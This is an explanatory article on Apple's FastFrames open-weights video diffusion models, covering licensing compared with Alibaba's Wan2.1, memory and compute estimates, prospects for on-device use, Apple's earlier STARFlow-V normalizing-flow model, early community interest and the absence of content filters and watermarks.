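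Alibaba's terms for Wan2.1 are much looser. It released the model under Apache 2.0, a common open-source licence that allows commercial use:

| | FastFrames-L | Wan2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Licence | Apple's research licence | Apache 2.0 |
| Commercial use | No | Yes |
| Modified versions | For research only | For any purpose |
| Stricter terms for a modified version | Not provided for | Allowed |
| Patent rights | None | Included for the contributors' own work |
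| Duration | Revocable | Perpetual |

Alibaba's Wan2.1 is licensed under Apache 2.0, which lets developers put their own terms on modified versions, so Apple could build on it and still exclude commercial use. Apple's restrictions don't apply to Wan2.1 itself, so a company that wanted a fast video model for a product could start from Wan2.1-14B and train its own small networks from the published description. It would have to check separately whether any patents prevented this, since Apple's licence grants no patent rights.

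### Open weights or open source?

NetEase's headline used the Chinese word for "open-source", although the article says the model is limited to non-commercial research. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the best-known definition of the term, requires a licence to allow use in any field, including business. FastFrames-L does not meet that requirement, regardless of how much of its code is public.

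"Open weights" is a better description, because anyone can download the parameters, inspect them, run them on their own computer and change them. None of this is possible with a model that a company offers only through a website. The term does not imply that commercial use is allowed or that the training data is available.

### How much memory the model needs

According to NetEase, the text-to-video program runs on Linux computers with Nvidia GPUs. Chou and colleagues give no memory requirement, but the two largest items are easy to estimate. With 16-bit numbers, 14.3 billion parameters take up 28.6 gigabytes. Wan2.1-14B has 40 blocks and 5,120 numbers per token, so a full KV cache needs

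32,760 tokens × 40 blocks × 2 lists × 5,120 numbers × 2 bytes ≈ 26.8 gigabytes

This agrees with the 25 gigabytes Krea reported for its cache, if Krea was counting in the slightly larger binary units. The text encoder adds about 11 gigabytes, but the program can move it off the GPU once it has processed the prompt. These are estimates for one GPU, in gigabytes:

| | FastFrames-S | FastFrames-L |
|---|---|---|
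| DiT parameters | 2.6 | 28.6 |
| Full KV cache | 6.0 | 26.8 |
| Total during generation | 8.6 | 55.4 |
| Total with the text encoder still loaded | about 20 | about 67 |

The pixel decoder, the KV refinement network and temporary results also need some memory. FastFrames-L should fit on an H100 with 80 gigabytes, and a B200 has more than twice as much memory. Nvidia's largest gaming card, the RTX 5090, has 32 gigabytes, which the DiT's parameters alone would nearly fill. FastFrames-S should fit on many gaming cards.

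Developers could shrink the large model by storing its numbers less precisely, a method called quantisation. With 8 bits per number, the parameters and the cache would together take up about 28 gigabytes, barely fitting on the RTX 5090. Developers could also shorten the cache, where each latent frame takes up almost 1.3 gigabytes and covers a quarter of a second of video at 16 FPS. With 8-bit parameters and a 16-bit cache of six latent frames, the total would be about 22 gigabytes, but the cache would hold only a second and a half of video. Chou and colleagues mention quantisation in their survey of earlier work but not among the optimisations they describe for FastFrames, so their quality scores are weak evidence of how well such a version would work.

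### What to expect from a single GPU

On one B200, a port of FastFrames-L that kept Apple's two small networks but lacked the faster DiT code would take about 185 milliseconds per turn, compared with 158 for Apple's version, and would still generate about 22 FPS. Developers moving the model to other software could therefore keep most of the improvement on one GPU without the DiT code, which is the hardest part to transfer.

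Apple hasn't published a time for FastFrames-L on a single H100. A DiT pass takes about 1.5 times as long on H100s as on B200s, both for FastFrames-S on one GPU and for FastFrames-L on eight. If the same ratio holds for FastFrames-L on one GPU, a turn would take about 240 milliseconds. That would give 17 FPS, just enough for playback at 16 FPS. The actual time could be longer, because a large model on a single GPU may make better use of the B200's extra computing power.

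Better software alone won't bring the delay on one B200 below 50 milliseconds. A rough count of the arithmetic shows why. About 12 billion of the DiT's parameters process every video token, and each requires one multiplication and one addition per token. Attention to a full cache adds about as much again:

2 × 12 billion × 1,560 tokens ≈ 37 trillion operations

4 × 1,560 × 32,760 × 5,120 × 40 blocks ≈ 42 trillion operations

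The factor of 4 in the second line covers a multiplication and an addition for matching queries with keys, and another of each for combining the values. The two passes in a turn therefore need almost 160 trillion operations. Nvidia rates the B200 at about 2,250 trillion per second for 16-bit numbers, so the passes would take 70 milliseconds even if the GPU never had to wait for data. To meet the limit on one card, developers would have to use lower precision, shorten the cache, remove a denoising pass or make the network smaller, any of which could reduce quality.

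The small LingBot needs less hardware than Apple's headline result suggests. On one B200 it takes 224 milliseconds per turn, compared with 1,085 for the official version, so one GPU can easily keep up with playback at 16 FPS. Most of the delay a user feels comes from waiting for playback, so using one GPU instead of eight would raise the average delay only from about 550 milliseconds to 720. Renting one B200 is probably enough to try live camera control.

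### Running it on a Mac or a phone

Apple hasn't released a version of FastFrames for its own devices. Chou and colleagues call on-device use "an exciting possibility" and list lighter hardware as future work. They also expect computing power to keep getting cheaper, but give no target device or speed.

A device sustaining 20 trillion operations per second would need about eight seconds per turn for FastFrames-L, and each turn produces only a quarter of a second of video. FastFrames-S would take about 1.3 seconds per turn. Comparing new tokens with the cache accounts for about 70% of the small model's arithmetic and about half of the large model's, so a shorter cache would speed up the small model more. It would also save memory, which is scarce on phones.

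Other projects run Wan-based models on Macs. FastMetal is one, and a developer has converted Krea's model to MLX, Apple's machine-learning library for its own chips. Neither is a version of FastFrames, and a model that runs on a Mac may not respond within 50 milliseconds. A FastFrames port would also have to include the pixel decoder and the KV refinement network, and replace the code that depends on Nvidia's CUDA graphs.

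Desktop computers may be a more realistic first step. Chou and colleagues cite ABot-World-0, a camera-controlled model from July 2026 that its developers run on a single desktop GPU. Apple's own tests used only data-centre GPUs, the slowest of which was the H100.

### Apple's earlier video model

Apple had already presented another video generator, STARFlow-V, in late 2025. It has 7 billion parameters and, like FastFrames-L, makes 480p video. Apple trained STARFlow-V itself, while FastFrames-L adapts a model from Alibaba. STARFlow-V is also a normalizing flow, unlike FastFrames-L.

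A normalizing flow learns an exactly reversible function f that turns real data into noise. To generate new data, a program draws noise z and computes x = f⁻¹(z). FastFrames-L also starts from noise, but it has to estimate a clean frame, add fresh noise and estimate again.

Exact reversal allows a flow to calculate how probable it considers any given example:

log p(x) = log p_noise(f(x)) + log |det(∂f/∂x)|

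The last term corrects for how much f stretches or squeezes the space around x. Suppose each data point is a single number and the model has learned f(x) = (x − 0.8)/0.5. A noise value of −0.4 becomes 0.8 + 0.5 × (−0.4) = 0.6. The noise follows a standard bell curve, whose density at −0.4 is 0.37. Because f doubles distances, the density at 0.6 is twice that, or 0.74.

Training a normalizing flow can directly raise the probability it assigns to real videos. The DMD stage of FastFrames-L's training can't do this and uses estimated scores instead. But every layer of a flow has to be reversible, which limits the design. Reversal can also be slow in a flow that processes data in order, because each value depends on the ones before it. Apple's researchers sped up STARFlow-V by solving for many values in parallel.

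Chou and colleagues didn't test STARFlow-V. A comparison couldn't show which method is better in general, because the two models also differ in size, training data and starting point.

### Early interest

By 20 November, two days after its release, FastFrames-L had 460 likes on Hugging Face. LensVLM-9B had 254 likes when Apple's account had about 7,500 followers, compared with 8,080 in November. Likes are more like bookmarks than a count of users, so they show that the release attracted attention but not how many people managed to run the model.

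By then, the Hugging Face user akhaliq had also built a community demo, which Apple links to from the model's page. A demo like this lets people judge the picture quality without renting a data-centre GPU. It is less useful for judging response time, because the prompt and the video travel over the internet and other users may be waiting for the same hardware.

Apple presented the work on its research site on 3 December, about two weeks after the weights appeared. The date comes from Labomaru's *FastFrames、動画拡散モデルの重みを公開 約8倍速に* (2026) ("FastFrames: video diffusion model weights released, about 8 times faster"), an article on a Japanese AI news site. The site describes the release as aimed at researchers but marks several other open models from the same week as ready to try. The article's headline does not use the term "open source".

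Labomaru's "8 times faster" figure compares FastFrames-S with Causal Forcing++, another model with 1.3 billion parameters. The article describes the slower model only as one of the best available, so readers could easily think that FastFrames-L matches the leading commercial video generators at eight times their speed. Apple's tests do not include that comparison.

### Safeguards

Neither Apple's paper nor the standard licence mentions a filter for prompts or finished videos, or a watermark identifying the output as AI-generated. The licence doesn't list forbidden kinds of content, but it requires users to obey the law and makes them responsible for the remaining risks.

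FastFrames-L may have inherited some protection against misuse from Wan2.1, because Alibaba filtered sexual content out of that model's training data. But such filters miss some material, and they don't stop someone from presenting a realistic but harmless-looking video as real. A user could also fine-tune the weights on the kind of material Alibaba removed.

A live service would have to add its own checks, which could increase the delay. On eight B200s, FastFrames-L leaves only 5 of Apple's 50 milliseconds for anything else. A filter that approved every group of four frames before the user saw them would have to finish in that time. It could instead check the frames during the next turn, but then the user would see the first frames of an unacceptable video before the filter stopped it.

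A watermark would be easier to add, because every frame passes through the pixel decoder. Apple could train the decoder to add a hidden pattern to each frame with little or no extra computation. But because the weights are open, users can replace any part of the program. FastFrames-L still produces ordinary latent frames for its cache update, so someone who wanted unmarked video could decode those frames, more slowly, with Wan2.1's original VAE decoder.
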